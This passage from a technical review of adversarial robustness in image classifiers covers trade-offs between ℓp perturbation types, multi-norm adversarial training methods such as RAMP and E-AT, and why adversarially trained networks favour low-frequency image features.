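A defender who does not know $T$ can measure only the variation over $S$, so the bound is useful only if small variation over $S$ implies small variation over $T$. This fails when $S$ allows no alterations, because every network then has zero variation over $S$. It holds for a linear feature under ℓp attacks, because changing the norm can multiply the feature's largest shift by only a limited factor. Dai and colleagues found a similar relationship in 315 saved versions of adversarially trained networks, but did not prove it for networks in general. They also acknowledge that the bound can be loose.

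They then added a penalty on the variation over $S$ to adversarial training. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10. In each column between "Training attack" and the last, the adversary may use either the training attack or the one named. In the last column, it may use any of the attacks.

| Training | Unaltered | Training attack | ℓ∞, 12/255 | ℓ2, 1 | Deformation | Colour | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
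| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 82.8 | 47.5 | 28.1 | 24.9 | 4.4 | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| With penalty | 72.9 | 48.8 | 33.7 | 24.4 | 18.6 | 48.8 | 12.6 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 88.5 | 66.7 | 6.4 | 34.7 | 0.8 | 66.5 | 0.3 |
| With penalty | 85.2 | 67.4 | 13.4 | 40.7 | 34.4 | 67.3 | 11.8 |

The largest gains were against deformations, even though the penalty used only alterations inside a norm ball. The ℓ∞-trained network gained nothing under ℓ2, and its accuracy on unaltered images fell by ten percentage points. When Dai and colleagues added the penalty to perceptual adversarial training, accuracy against the worst of four attacks rose from 2.1% to 24.9% at a small training radius, but only from 27.8% to 28.8% at a larger one.

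### What partial transfer implies

How far robustness transfers depends strongly on the pair of perturbation types. The ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy under ℓ∞ noise was 47.5%. Adding the colour attack did not lower it, but adding deformations reduced it to 4.4%. Some features must therefore be robust under several perturbation sets, as with the networks trained against both noise and rotation.

Failures to carry over are harder to interpret. The traffic-sign network trained for ℓ∞ certificates clearly holds up under ℓ∞ perturbations but fails under ℓ1 ones. The ℓ1 attack may exploit a weakness in the network's weights that ℓ∞ training did not penalize, so the failure does not show that the patterns the network learned from the data are fragile under ℓ1.

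## Trade-offs between ℓp perturbation types in a single classifier

Transfer tests use networks trained against one type of perturbation, so a failure under another type may only mean that training never covered it. Researchers can rule out this explanation by training one network against several types at once. If that network is still less robust to each type than a network trained against that type alone, the types may require different features.

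### Average and union risk

Tramèr and Boneh measure a classifier's error against several perturbation sets $S_1, \ldots, S_n$ in two ways. Let $R(f; S)$ be the share of inputs that the classifier $f$ gets wrong when the adversary may use any alteration in $S$. Then

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(f; S_i), \qquad R_{\text{union}} = R(f;\, S_1 \cup \cdots \cup S_n).$$

The average risk is the mean of the risks measured separately for each perturbation type. The union risk is measured with the adversary choosing the most damaging type for each input, so it is never lower than the average risk. Union accuracy is one minus the union risk.

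The difference between the two risks depends on how many images fail under both perturbation types. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) splits the union error for two norms into the error under the more damaging norm and the share of images that withstand that norm but fail under the other. If a classifier has an error of 40% under each norm, its union error is 40% when the same images fail under both and 80% when no image fails under both.

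Two perturbation types are mutually exclusive if no classifier has a lower average risk across the two than one that always gives the same answer. With two equally common classes, that average risk is at least one half. Tramèr and Boneh write the threshold as one divided by the number of classes, which equals the risk of a constant guess only when there are two classes. With ten equally common classes, their threshold would be 10%, but a constant guess is wrong 90% of the time.

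### The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ theorem

Tramèr and Boneh's first theorem proves that ℓ∞ perturbations of radius $2\eta$ and ℓ1 perturbations of radius 2 are mutually exclusive in the artificial task with one strong coordinate and $d$ weak ones, whose means are $\eta$ times the label.

The proof compares two attacks. The ℓ∞ adversary moves every weak coordinate by $2\eta$ towards the wrong class, which changes its mean from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. The ℓ1 adversary uses its whole budget to flip the sign of the strong coordinate. An input from class +1 after the ℓ∞ attack then has the same distribution as an input from class −1 after the ℓ1 attack. In both cases, the strong coordinate points to +1 and the weak coordinates point to −1. A classifier cannot tell the two cases apart, so either prediction is wrong in one of them.

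To turn this into a bound, let $p$ be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on such an input, and $p'$ the probability that it answers +1 on the opposite mixture, with the strong coordinate pointing to −1 and the weak ones to +1. Its accuracies under the two attacks are

$$\tfrac12\,(1 + p - p') \;\;\text{for ℓ∞}, \qquad \tfrac12\,(1 + p' - p) \;\;\text{for ℓ1}.$$

The classifier's accuracies under the two attacks always add up to 1. Stronger attacks within the same radii can only lower this sum, so the average error across the two perturbation types is at least one half.

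With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a classifier that uses only the strong coordinate has 95% accuracy under this ℓ∞ attack and 5% under this ℓ1 attack. A classifier that averages the weak coordinates has 0.1% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack and 99.9% under the ℓ1 attack. Tramèr and Boneh note that the argument extends to other pairs of dual norms, though not to ℓ2 paired with itself.

The conflict also depends on the radii. If the ℓ1 radius drops below 1, the strong coordinate alone gives 95% accuracy against both adversaries. If the ℓ∞ radius drops from 0.06 to 0.015, the average of the weak coordinates gives at least 93% against both.

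### Training against ℓ1 and ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10

Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of training a network against several attacks. Both run every attack on each image. The "max" strategy trains only on the perturbed image with the highest loss, while the "avg" strategy trains on all of them.

Both need a fast ℓ1 attack. The standard gradient step for ℓ1 changes a single value at a time, which is very slow. Tramèr and Boneh instead changed the values with the largest gradients all at once. They chose the share of values to change at random from between 0.5% and 20%, because networks trained with a fixed share did not become robust in general.

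The table shows percentage accuracy for wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 and an ℓ1 radius of 2000/255, or about 7.8.

| Trained against | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| ℓ1 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Both, "avg" | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Both, "max" | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

Without any trade-off, one network could match both specialists and reach a union accuracy of up to 66.2%. The best network fell about five points short. The conflict is far milder than in the theorem, where the two accuracies can add up to at most 100%, compared with 128% here.

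The failures also overlap almost completely. Only 1.4% of images withstood the ℓ1 attack but failed under ℓ∞, and 4.6% did the reverse. Tramèr and Boneh take this as a hint that some images are easier to classify robustly regardless of the perturbation type.

### Gradient masking on MNIST

Joint training worked much worse on MNIST, where the radii were 0.3 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 10 for ℓ1. The three specialists kept 91.1%, 71.8% and 78.5% accuracy against the attacks they were trained on, so a union accuracy of 71.8% would have meant no trade-off. The best jointly trained network reached 52.4%.

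Part of the shortfall came from gradient masking, in which a network's gradients don't guide an attack to damaging perturbations that exist. The ℓ∞-trained network showed clear signs of this under ℓ2 attacks, keeping 78.1% accuracy against projected gradient descent but only 14.0% against an attack that uses only the network's decisions.

Tramèr and Boneh traced this to the network's first layer, which had learned filters of the form

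$$z = \max\big(0,\; \alpha\,(x - 0.3)\big),$$

where $x$ is a pixel value and $\alpha$ a positive constant. Most MNIST pixels are background, with a value of 0. An ℓ∞ adversary can raise them only to 0.3, where the filter still outputs zero, so the filter gives real protection against ℓ∞ attacks. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 adversary can raise a few pixels well above 0.3 and switch the filter on. But a tiny increase from 0 has no effect on the filter, so its gradient there is zero and doesn't show which pixels to raise. The loss looks like a step, flat until the pixel crosses the threshold.

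The jointly trained networks learned the same filters. The gradient-based attacks used in their training missed many damaging ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations, so the training loss stayed low even though the networks were still vulnerable to them. The ℓ2-trained network did not learn these filters, and its robustness was real. Yet it scored only 74.7% against ℓ2 projected gradient descent, the type of attack it was trained to resist, while the ℓ∞-trained network scored 78.1%. The MNIST result therefore reflects both a failure of training and whatever real conflict exists between the norms.

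### One attack over the whole union

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, argued that the earlier strategies settle on poor compromises because each attack explores only its own ball. Their method, multi steepest descent, builds a single attack for all the norms:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current altered image.
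2. Propose one step for each norm. The ℓ∞ step moves every value by the same amount, the ℓ2 step follows the gradient, and the ℓ1 step changes only the values with the largest gradients.
3. Move each proposal back inside its own ball if it has left it.
4. Keep the proposal with the highest loss and repeat from there.

The search can move from one ball to another, but it always ends inside one of them. On MNIST, with the same radii as Tramèr and Boneh, training with it gave a union accuracy of 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for the best earlier method in the same tests. On CIFAR-10, with radii of 0.03, 0.5 and 12 for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1, the figures were 47.0% and 40.6%. Since only the training procedure had changed, at least part of the earlier gap came from optimisation.

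### Why ℓ1 and ℓ∞ may be enough

All these methods train the classifier on every norm it is meant to resist. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, argued that training on only ℓ1 and ℓ∞ can also make it robust to the norms between them.

The argument depends on their earlier guarantee for linear classifiers, which gave an ℓ2 radius of about $\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty}$. For any $p$ between 1 and infinity, the guaranteed radius is about $\varepsilon_1^{1/p}\,\varepsilon_\infty^{1-1/p}$.

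A linear classifier that is robust at the usual CIFAR-10 radii of 12 for ℓ1 and 8/255 for ℓ∞ has a guaranteed ℓ2 radius of 0.61, which covers the usual 0.5. For a classifier with a curved boundary, the guarantee is only about 0.22. Croce and Hein conjecture that neural networks behave approximately like linear classifiers, because many are linear in small regions.

The training method E-AT uses either an ℓ1 or an ℓ∞ attack on each batch of images, and more often chooses the norm against which the network is weaker. One pass through the training images takes 160 seconds with E-AT, compared with 306 for multi steepest descent and 466 for the "max" strategy.

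Croce and Hein also used it to adapt networks that were already robust in one norm. They trained an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 for three more epochs. Its ℓ1 accuracy rose from 7.7% to 48.7% and its ℓ2 accuracy from 59.8% to 68.1%, while its ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 48.1% to 44.3%. The union accuracy rose from 7.7% to 42.2%. Three epochs probably did not replace most of what the network had learned, so many of its original features were probably usable under ℓ1 as well.

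### RAMP and the current figures

In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) observed that fine-tuning an ℓ∞-robust network on ℓ1 attacks quickly destroys much of its ℓ∞ robustness. RAMP adds two components to the "max" strategy. The first penalises differences between the network's outputs on the ℓ∞- and ℓ1-perturbed versions of each image that it still classifies correctly under the ℓ∞ attack. The second computes an ordinary training update on unaltered images and keeps it only in layers where it points in a similar direction to the adversarial update. It then scales the kept part by how closely the two updates agree and blends it with the adversarial update.

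Jiang and Singh say they chose ℓ1 and ℓ∞ because those balls have the largest volumes. But at these radii the ℓ2 ball has a larger volume than the ℓ1 ball, so Croce and Hein's argument is a better reason for the choice.

The next table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 with the same ResNet-18 architecture trained from scratch and the same radii of 8/255, 0.5 and 12. All figures are percentages. Jiang and Singh trained the RAMP network, and the other results come from Croce and Hein.

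| Training method | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random norm for each batch | 83.9 | 40.7 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 40.4 |
| "Avg" | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 40.1 |
| "Max" | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 |
| E-AT | 82.2 | 42.7 | 67.5 | 53.6 | 42.4 |
| RAMP | 81.2 | 46.0 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 44.6 |

The top three union accuracies differ by less than the variation between training runs, so the advantage over the "max" strategy that Maini and colleagues reported does not appear here. E-AT does not train on ℓ2 attacks, but its ℓ2 accuracy is about as high as that of the methods that do. When Jiang and Singh raised the ℓ2 radius to 1.5, well beyond the 0.61 that the linear argument covers, E-AT's ℓ2 accuracy dropped to 25.5%, compared with 35.7% for the "max" strategy.

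In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) added a penalty to RAMP that reduces correlations between a network's weights. They report the highest union accuracies so far at two less common settings, but the gains over RAMP are only 0.8 and 0.4 percentage points, and RAMP's results vary by about 0.6 points between runs at the usual radii.

Results from different settings are not comparable, because the radii and the network both have a large effect.

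| Source | Dataset and network | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | MNIST | 0.3 | 2 | 10 | 58.4 |
| Tramèr and Boneh | CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 4/255 | not tested | 7.8 | 61.1 |
| Jin and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2/255 | 0.5 | 12 | 59.9 |
| Jiang and Singh | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 | 44.6 |
| Jin and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 1.5 | 12 | 37.5 |
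| Jiang and Singh | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, extra data | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 | 53.3 |
| Jiang and Singh | ImageNet, XCiT-S transformer | 4/255 | 2 | 255 | 29.1 |

### Certificates for several norms

Attacks cannot prove that a network is robust, so some researchers train networks for certified robustness in several ℓp norms at once. Croce and Hein's earlier method provided such certificates, but only for small networks and small perturbation radii.

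Jiang and colleagues use interval bounds, which track the range of values that each unit in the network can take as the input varies. They certify an image if the lowest possible score for its true class exceeds the highest possible score for every other class. Like RAMP, their method penalises differences between the norms, in this case differences in how far the bounds for each class lie from those for the true class.

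On CIFAR-10, a network trained for certified ℓ∞ robustness was certified on 36.3% of images under ℓ∞, but on only 3.5% under the union of ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 perturbations (radii 8/255, 0.5 and 1). A network trained for certified ℓ2 robustness was certified on 56.5% of images under ℓ2 and none under ℓ∞. Fine-tuning for both norms raised the union figure to 29.3%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell to 40.2%, from 51.8% for the ℓ∞ network. The best union figures were 70.5% on MNIST (radii 0.3, 1 and 2) and 23.5% on TinyImageNet (radii 1/255, 36/255 and 72/255).

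These figures understate robustness because an image without a certificate may still withstand every allowed perturbation. The ℓ1 radius on CIFAR-10 is also only a twelfth of the usual radius.

### Conflicts among many attacks

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, measured conflicts between ℓp attacks and attacks that imitate effects such as fog, blur and JPEG compression. They fine-tuned an ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 for three epochs against one attack at a time and recorded how its accuracy changed under every attack.

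The resulting matrix is not symmetric. Training on ℓp attacks improved robustness to most of the other attacks, but training on most of those reduced ℓp robustness. The changes added up to −0.355, a net loss. Training against one attack that alters individual pixels even lowered accuracy under that attack. A conflict between features cannot explain this drop, because only one perturbation type is involved.

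Wang and colleagues attribute much of the damage to parameter drift. Training on one attack for too long moves the network's weights away from the region that works well against the others. They derive a limit on how far the weights can safely move, which shrinks when the attacks' gradients point in different directions or when the loss has high curvature.

Their remedy is to train on a new attack at every step, chosen by estimating how much each one helps or harms robustness to the others. Over ten epochs, average accuracy rose from 31.1% to 52.9% under the three ℓp attacks and from 35.9% to 50.7% under 18 others. Choosing attacks at random did nearly as well, so much of the conflict in the matrix seems to come from training on one attack at a time. However, these are averages, and the union accuracy over all 21 attacks could be much lower.

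### Whether the trade-off is inherent

The theorem proves that a conflict can be unavoidable, but only for one artificial distribution with independent coordinates. On real images, the remaining gap could also come from limited training data, a network that is too simple, or a training procedure that misses the best solution.

Jiang and Singh's ResNet-18 trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations scored 47.4% at a radius of 8/255, and a jointly trained network should not be expected to do better. RAMP reached a union accuracy of 44.6%, so the gap is fairly small, at about three points.

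Optimisation alone can produce differences of that size. Jiang and Singh applied RAMP to three ResNet-18 networks that had first been trained to resist ℓ∞, ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks, and obtained union accuracies of 42.9%, 41.5% and 39.4% respectively. The architecture, dataset and final training method were the same, so the starting point made a difference of up to 3.5 points. If any training procedure produced a network that matched the specialists on the same data, it would show that the gap is not inherent.

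A classifier that is too simple can also create an apparent conflict. Tramèr and Boneh describe versions of their artificial task in which a non-linear classifier can withstand both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks but no linear one can. If capacity were the limit on real images, jointly trained networks should fit even their training set poorly, but Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 networks fitted theirs perfectly, apparently even under attack. With extra training data, moving from WideResNet-28-10 to the much larger WideResNet-70-16 raised RAMP's union accuracy only from 52.9% to 53.3%.

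Perfect accuracy on training images with much lower accuracy on new ones suggests a shortage of data. A ResNet-50 trained with RAMP and no extra data reached only 43.3%, although its architecture is also different. But extra data helps specialists too, so higher union accuracy does not show that the trade-off has shrunk. A better test would be to train specialists and joint networks on progressively larger datasets and check whether the gap between them closes.

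Evidence for an inherent conflict would have to come from the images themselves. If one altered picture lies within the ℓ∞ radius of a cat image and the ℓ1 radius of a dog image, no classifier can be robust on both originals. Any pair can easily be checked by reducing every difference between the two images by up to 8/255 and seeing whether the remaining differences add up to 12 or less. Finding no such pairs would not rule out a conflict. In the artificial task, random noise keeps almost all sampled inputs far apart, but the conflict still exists because the two attacked distributions coincide.

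Human judgements could be evidence against an inherent conflict. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would correctly classify about 90% of CIFAR-10 images attacked at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. If people did equally well on ℓ1 attacks of radius 12, their union accuracy would be at least 80%, far above any network's in the table.

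## Why adversarial training favours low-frequency features

The conflicts between ℓp norms arise mainly because some features are concentrated in a few pixels and others are spread over many. Spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness varies across the image, matters in largely the same way under each norm. At the usual radii, adversarial training under any of them tends to favour coarse patterns over fine detail.

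### Images as sums of waves

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, which are striped patterns of regularly rising and falling brightness. For a grey image of 32 × 32 pixels, nearly all the waves have the form

$$w(m,n) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{1024}}\,\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{2\pi(um+vn)}{32}\Big)$$

or the same form with a sine. Here $m$ and $n$ give the pixel's position, and $u$ and $v$ are the numbers of cycles across and down the image. A wave with one cycle fades from light to dark and back once, while a wave with 16 cycles alternates from one pixel to the next. The image's coefficient for a wave is the dot product of the two, and it measures how strongly the wave is present. The 1,024 coefficients carry the same information as the 1,024 pixels.

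The waves are orthonormal, meaning that each has Euclidean length 1 and any two have a dot product of zero. An alteration therefore has the same ℓ2 size in pixels as in coefficients.

In natural images, the coefficients shrink as frequency rises. *Visual adaptation and the amplitude spectra of radiological images* gives the usual rule that average contrast falls roughly in inverse proportion to frequency, so waves with 20 cycles are about a twentieth as strong as waves with one cycle. *A toolbox for calculating quantitative image properties in aesthetics research* links this pattern to the similar structure of natural scenes at different levels of zoom.

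### Two equally accurate coefficients

Suppose a low-frequency coefficient averages +2 in one class and −2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A high-frequency coefficient averages +0.1 and −0.1 in the same two classes, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each mean is two standard deviations from zero, so the sign of either coefficient gives the right class 97.7% of the time.

An ℓ2 adversary with a radius of 0.5 can move either coefficient by 0.5. This lowers the first coefficient's mean from 2 to 1.5, which leaves 93.3% accuracy. It moves the second's mean from 0.1 to −0.4, eight standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and accuracy falls to almost zero.

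If the two coefficients vary independently, the best ordinary linear classifier gives the high-frequency one 20 times as much weight as the low-frequency one, because the high-frequency one varies so little within each class. This classifier is 99.8% accurate on unaltered images and almost always wrong under the attack. The best linear classifier against the attack gives the high-frequency coefficient only a fifth of the weight of the low-frequency one. It is 97.8% accurate on unaltered images and 93.4% accurate under attack. Adversarial training likewise pushes a model to drop the high-frequency feature, which somewhat lowers its accuracy on unaltered images.

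Random noise has a similar but weaker effect. Independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every pixel adds noise of the same size to every coefficient. Accuracy stays at 97.7% with the low-frequency coefficient but falls to 81.4% with the high-frequency one.

### Why the choice of norm matters little here

By the dual-norm rule, the damage an adversary can do to a linear feature depends on a norm of its weights. Here the weights are the wave itself. Every wave has a Euclidean length of 1. On a 32 × 32 image, the absolute weights sum to between 23 and 32, and the largest weight is between 0.031 and 0.044. Each of these norms varies across waves by a factor of at most about 1.4, whereas the class means in the example differ by a factor of 20. The table shows percentage accuracy at the usual CIFAR-10 radii for waves with typical weights.

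| Adversary | Low-frequency coefficient | High-frequency coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| ℓ2, radius 0.5 | 93.3 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞, radius 8/255 | 86.4 | 0.0 |
| ℓ1, radius 12 | 92.9 | 0.0 |

All three norm balls allow perturbations of almost the same size at every frequency, so the order in which the coefficients fail depends on the data. If natural images had stronger high frequencies than low ones, the order would reverse in all three norms.

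This argument covers only single linear coefficients. A combination of many independent high-frequency coefficients could survive an ℓ2 attack that destroys each of them alone, just as the average of the weak coordinates did. The norm also matters again for combinations. For example, a single pixel's value combines all frequencies, and an ℓ∞ adversary can shift it only about 1/29 as far as a typical wave's coefficient.

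The argument also assumes that the norm gives all frequencies equal weight. If the adversary could instead move each coefficient by half its standard deviation, both coefficients would keep 93.3% accuracy and be equally robust. The preference for low frequencies therefore depends on the threat model, even though it hardly depends on $p$.

### Sensitivity to one wave at a time

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested how trained networks respond to each frequency. They first showed that both low and high frequencies are useful for classifying images. Networks trained and tested on ImageNet pictures containing only low frequencies, which look like blobs of colour, reached over 30% accuracy, and networks given only high frequencies, which are nearly invisible to people, reached about 50%.

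They then compared three CIFAR-10 networks: one trained normally, one trained adversarially and one trained on images with added Gaussian noise. They added each wave in turn to 1,000 test images, at an ℓ2 size of 4 and with a random sign in each colour channel, and recorded each network's error rate. Plotting these error rates by frequency maps the network's sensitivity.

The ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The other two were far less sensitive to high frequencies but somewhat more sensitive to the lowest. In a further test that added random noise of ℓ2 norm 8 only at the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the other two.

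Yin and colleagues also attacked the networks with projected gradient descent and averaged the spectra of the successful perturbations. The perturbations were spread evenly over all frequencies for the ordinary network, whereas for the adversarially trained network they were concentrated at low frequencies, much like natural images. This fits the sensitivity maps, because an attack concentrates on whatever the network is sensitive to.

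### Gains on noise, losses on fog

A network that relies more on low frequencies should do worse when a corruption changes them. Yin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with 15 common corruptions at five levels of severity. Random noise affects all frequencies equally, blurring mostly removes high ones, and fog and reduced contrast mostly change low ones. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over the five levels.

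| Images | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 68.8 | 85.6 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |

Adversarial training gained 15 percentage points on both kinds of noise and 23 on glass blur, but lost 17 on fog. It also lost five points on contrast, but this is weaker evidence because it lost nine on unaltered images. Training with Gaussian noise shows the trade-off more clearly, because it lost 25 points on contrast and under three on unaltered images. Across all the corruptions, both methods helped more when a larger share of the change was at high frequencies.

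The trade-off is avoidable. Training with AutoAugment, which applies varied image transformations, improved accuracy on all the corruptions in the table, even though Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast changes to keep the test fair.

Frequency also does not explain one of their results. They trained a network on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog, expecting it to handle fog better. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because so much of the content of natural images is at low frequencies. Fog also differs from random noise in how its waves line up, which an average spectrum does not show.

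### What adversarially trained networks read

Later studies removed high frequencies from the input to see how much each network needed them. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022) tested an adversarially trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*. Keeping only the lowest-frequency quarter of the coefficients reduced its accuracy on unattacked images from 76.7% to 74.2%.

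They also found that the adversarially trained network's first-layer filters were smoother than those of an ordinary network. During training, the ratio of the constant part of the first layer's responses to the varying part rose from about 1 to 6.36 in the adversarially trained network, and to 2.03 in the ordinary one. This measure is crude because it counts only the constant part as low-frequency.

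*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) repeated the filtering test on three datasets with ResNet-18 networks. The next table gives percentage accuracy on two of the datasets when the filter keeps a quarter or half of the frequency range in each direction.

| Dataset and training | Quarter | Half | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
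| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 17.9 | 46.7 | 94.4 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 57.8 | 78.6 | 82.0 |
| TinyImageNet, ordinary | 3.0 | 18.4 | 60.5 |
| TinyImageNet, adversarial | 15.0 | 32.2 | 46.6 |

Given only the lower half of the frequency range, the adversarially trained network keeps 96% of its accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 69% on TinyImageNet. The larger TinyImageNet images evidently contain finer detail that the network still uses after adversarial training, so the cut-off for "low frequency" varies between datasets.

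The ordinary networks' low scores don't show that they ignore low frequencies, because removing fine detail also disturbs a network that uses both. A network trained on the half-range CIFAR-10 images classified them with 91.5% accuracy, so the images still contained most of the information needed to classify them.

The same tendency appears in larger models. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet and found that adversarial training increased reliance on low frequencies and reduced reliance on high ones. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, shifts its first-layer filters towards low frequencies.

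### Data and architecture

If the data's spectrum sets the order, changing the spectrum should change what networks are sensitive to. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, tested this by swapping the low and high frequencies of every image and training new networks on the result. For each frequency band, they measured the smallest ℓ2 change within that band that altered a network's prediction.

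On normal MNIST and ImageNet images, this distance was short at low frequencies and long at high ones. A short distance shows that the network uses features in that band. After the swap, the distances largely swapped too, so they came mainly from the data. On CIFAR-10, the distances were fairly even to begin with, which suggests that ordinary networks use features at all frequencies. Adversarial training lengthened the distances most at high frequencies on all three datasets. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022) add a theoretical reason in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*. In a simplified linear network, penalising large weights suppresses the response to frequencies that are weak in the training data, and this effect is stronger in deeper networks.

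The dataset also affects how visible the change is. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) found that adversarial training moved the networks' sensitivity from high to low frequencies on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, ordinary networks were already most sensitive to low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training only concentrated their sensitivity there further. The spectra for ordinary networks looked much the same under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, as the dual-norm argument predicts.

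A network's architecture also affects which features it learns. Most convolutional networks use filters only a few pixels wide, and a filter that small responds to a wide range of frequencies. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) argue in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* that this pushes networks towards high-frequency features. They added a faint high-frequency signal to CIFAR-10 images to indicate each image's class, then trained several linear networks on them. A three-layer network with small filters reached 98.5% accuracy, compared with 41.0% for one whose filters covered the whole image. Both were trained on the same data, so the data's frequency spectrum alone does not determine which features a network learns.

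Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, lack this bias. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) filtered attacked images and swapped frequency bands between attacked and unaltered images. The damaging part of an attack was at middle and high frequencies for ordinary convolutional networks, but at low and middle frequencies for transformers and adversarially trained convolutional networks. The ordinary transformers were still not robust at all to the full attack, so finding the damaging part at lower frequencies does not show that a network is robust.

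Networks can also acquire such a spectrum without adversarial training. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) trained a linear classifier on the internal responses of a diffusion model, which learns to generate images by removing noise from them. The classifier withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary network, and attacks on it contained little high-frequency content, like attacks on adversarially trained networks. Noise obscures weak high-frequency coefficients first, so learning to remove it may favour low frequencies for the same reason that adversarial training does.

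Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, found a less regular pattern in ImageNet networks trained to match activity in the human visual cortex. As expected, attacks on the more robust networks had more power below 3.5 cycles per image and less at 56–112 cycles. But these attacks also had less power at 7–14 cycles and more at 28–56, where the link with robustness was strongest. The results were similar for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Training networks directly to prefer low frequencies made them only modestly more robust.

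## Whether low frequency is what makes a feature robust

Adversarially trained networks tend to rely on low frequencies, but this correlation doesn't show that low frequency is what makes a feature robust. If it were, attacks confined to low frequencies should have little effect, and making a network rely on low frequencies should protect it even without adversarial training. Experiments have contradicted both predictions on some datasets and supported them only weakly on others.

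### Attacks confined to low frequencies

In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) attacked ImageNet networks using only part of the frequency spectrum. In a typical test, the attack could use 128 × 128 of an image's 299 × 299 frequencies, or about 18%, chosen from the low, middle or high part of the spectrum or at random. Keeping the number of frequencies the same separates the effect of low frequencies from the effect of having fewer directions to search.

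The low-frequency attack was the most successful of the four against every target. The targets were an undefended network, an adversarially trained one, and that same network behind each of four filters or random transformations from the top entries in a 2017 competition. Unrestricted attacks at an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255 worked much better on the undefended network than on the defended ones. With low-frequency attacks, most of this difference disappeared. The winning entry's noise filter added no protection to the network behind it.

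Sharma and colleagues conclude that these defences depended on attacks being high-frequency. However, their attacks used an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255, four times the radius now commonly used on ImageNet. At 16/255, an attacker can add a smooth wave whose peaks and troughs differ by an eighth of the full brightness range. The low-frequency changes were visible, although the pictures still showed the same objects. Low-frequency features that fail at this radius might survive at a smaller one.

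On CIFAR-10, restricting the attack to low frequencies made it weaker. Its success rate against an adversarially trained network fell from 54.6% with all 32 × 32 frequencies to 26.5% with only the lowest 4 × 4. The network misclassifies 12.9% of unaltered images, and the success rates appear to include these errors. The 4 × 4 attack still roughly doubled the network's errors while using under 2% of the frequencies.

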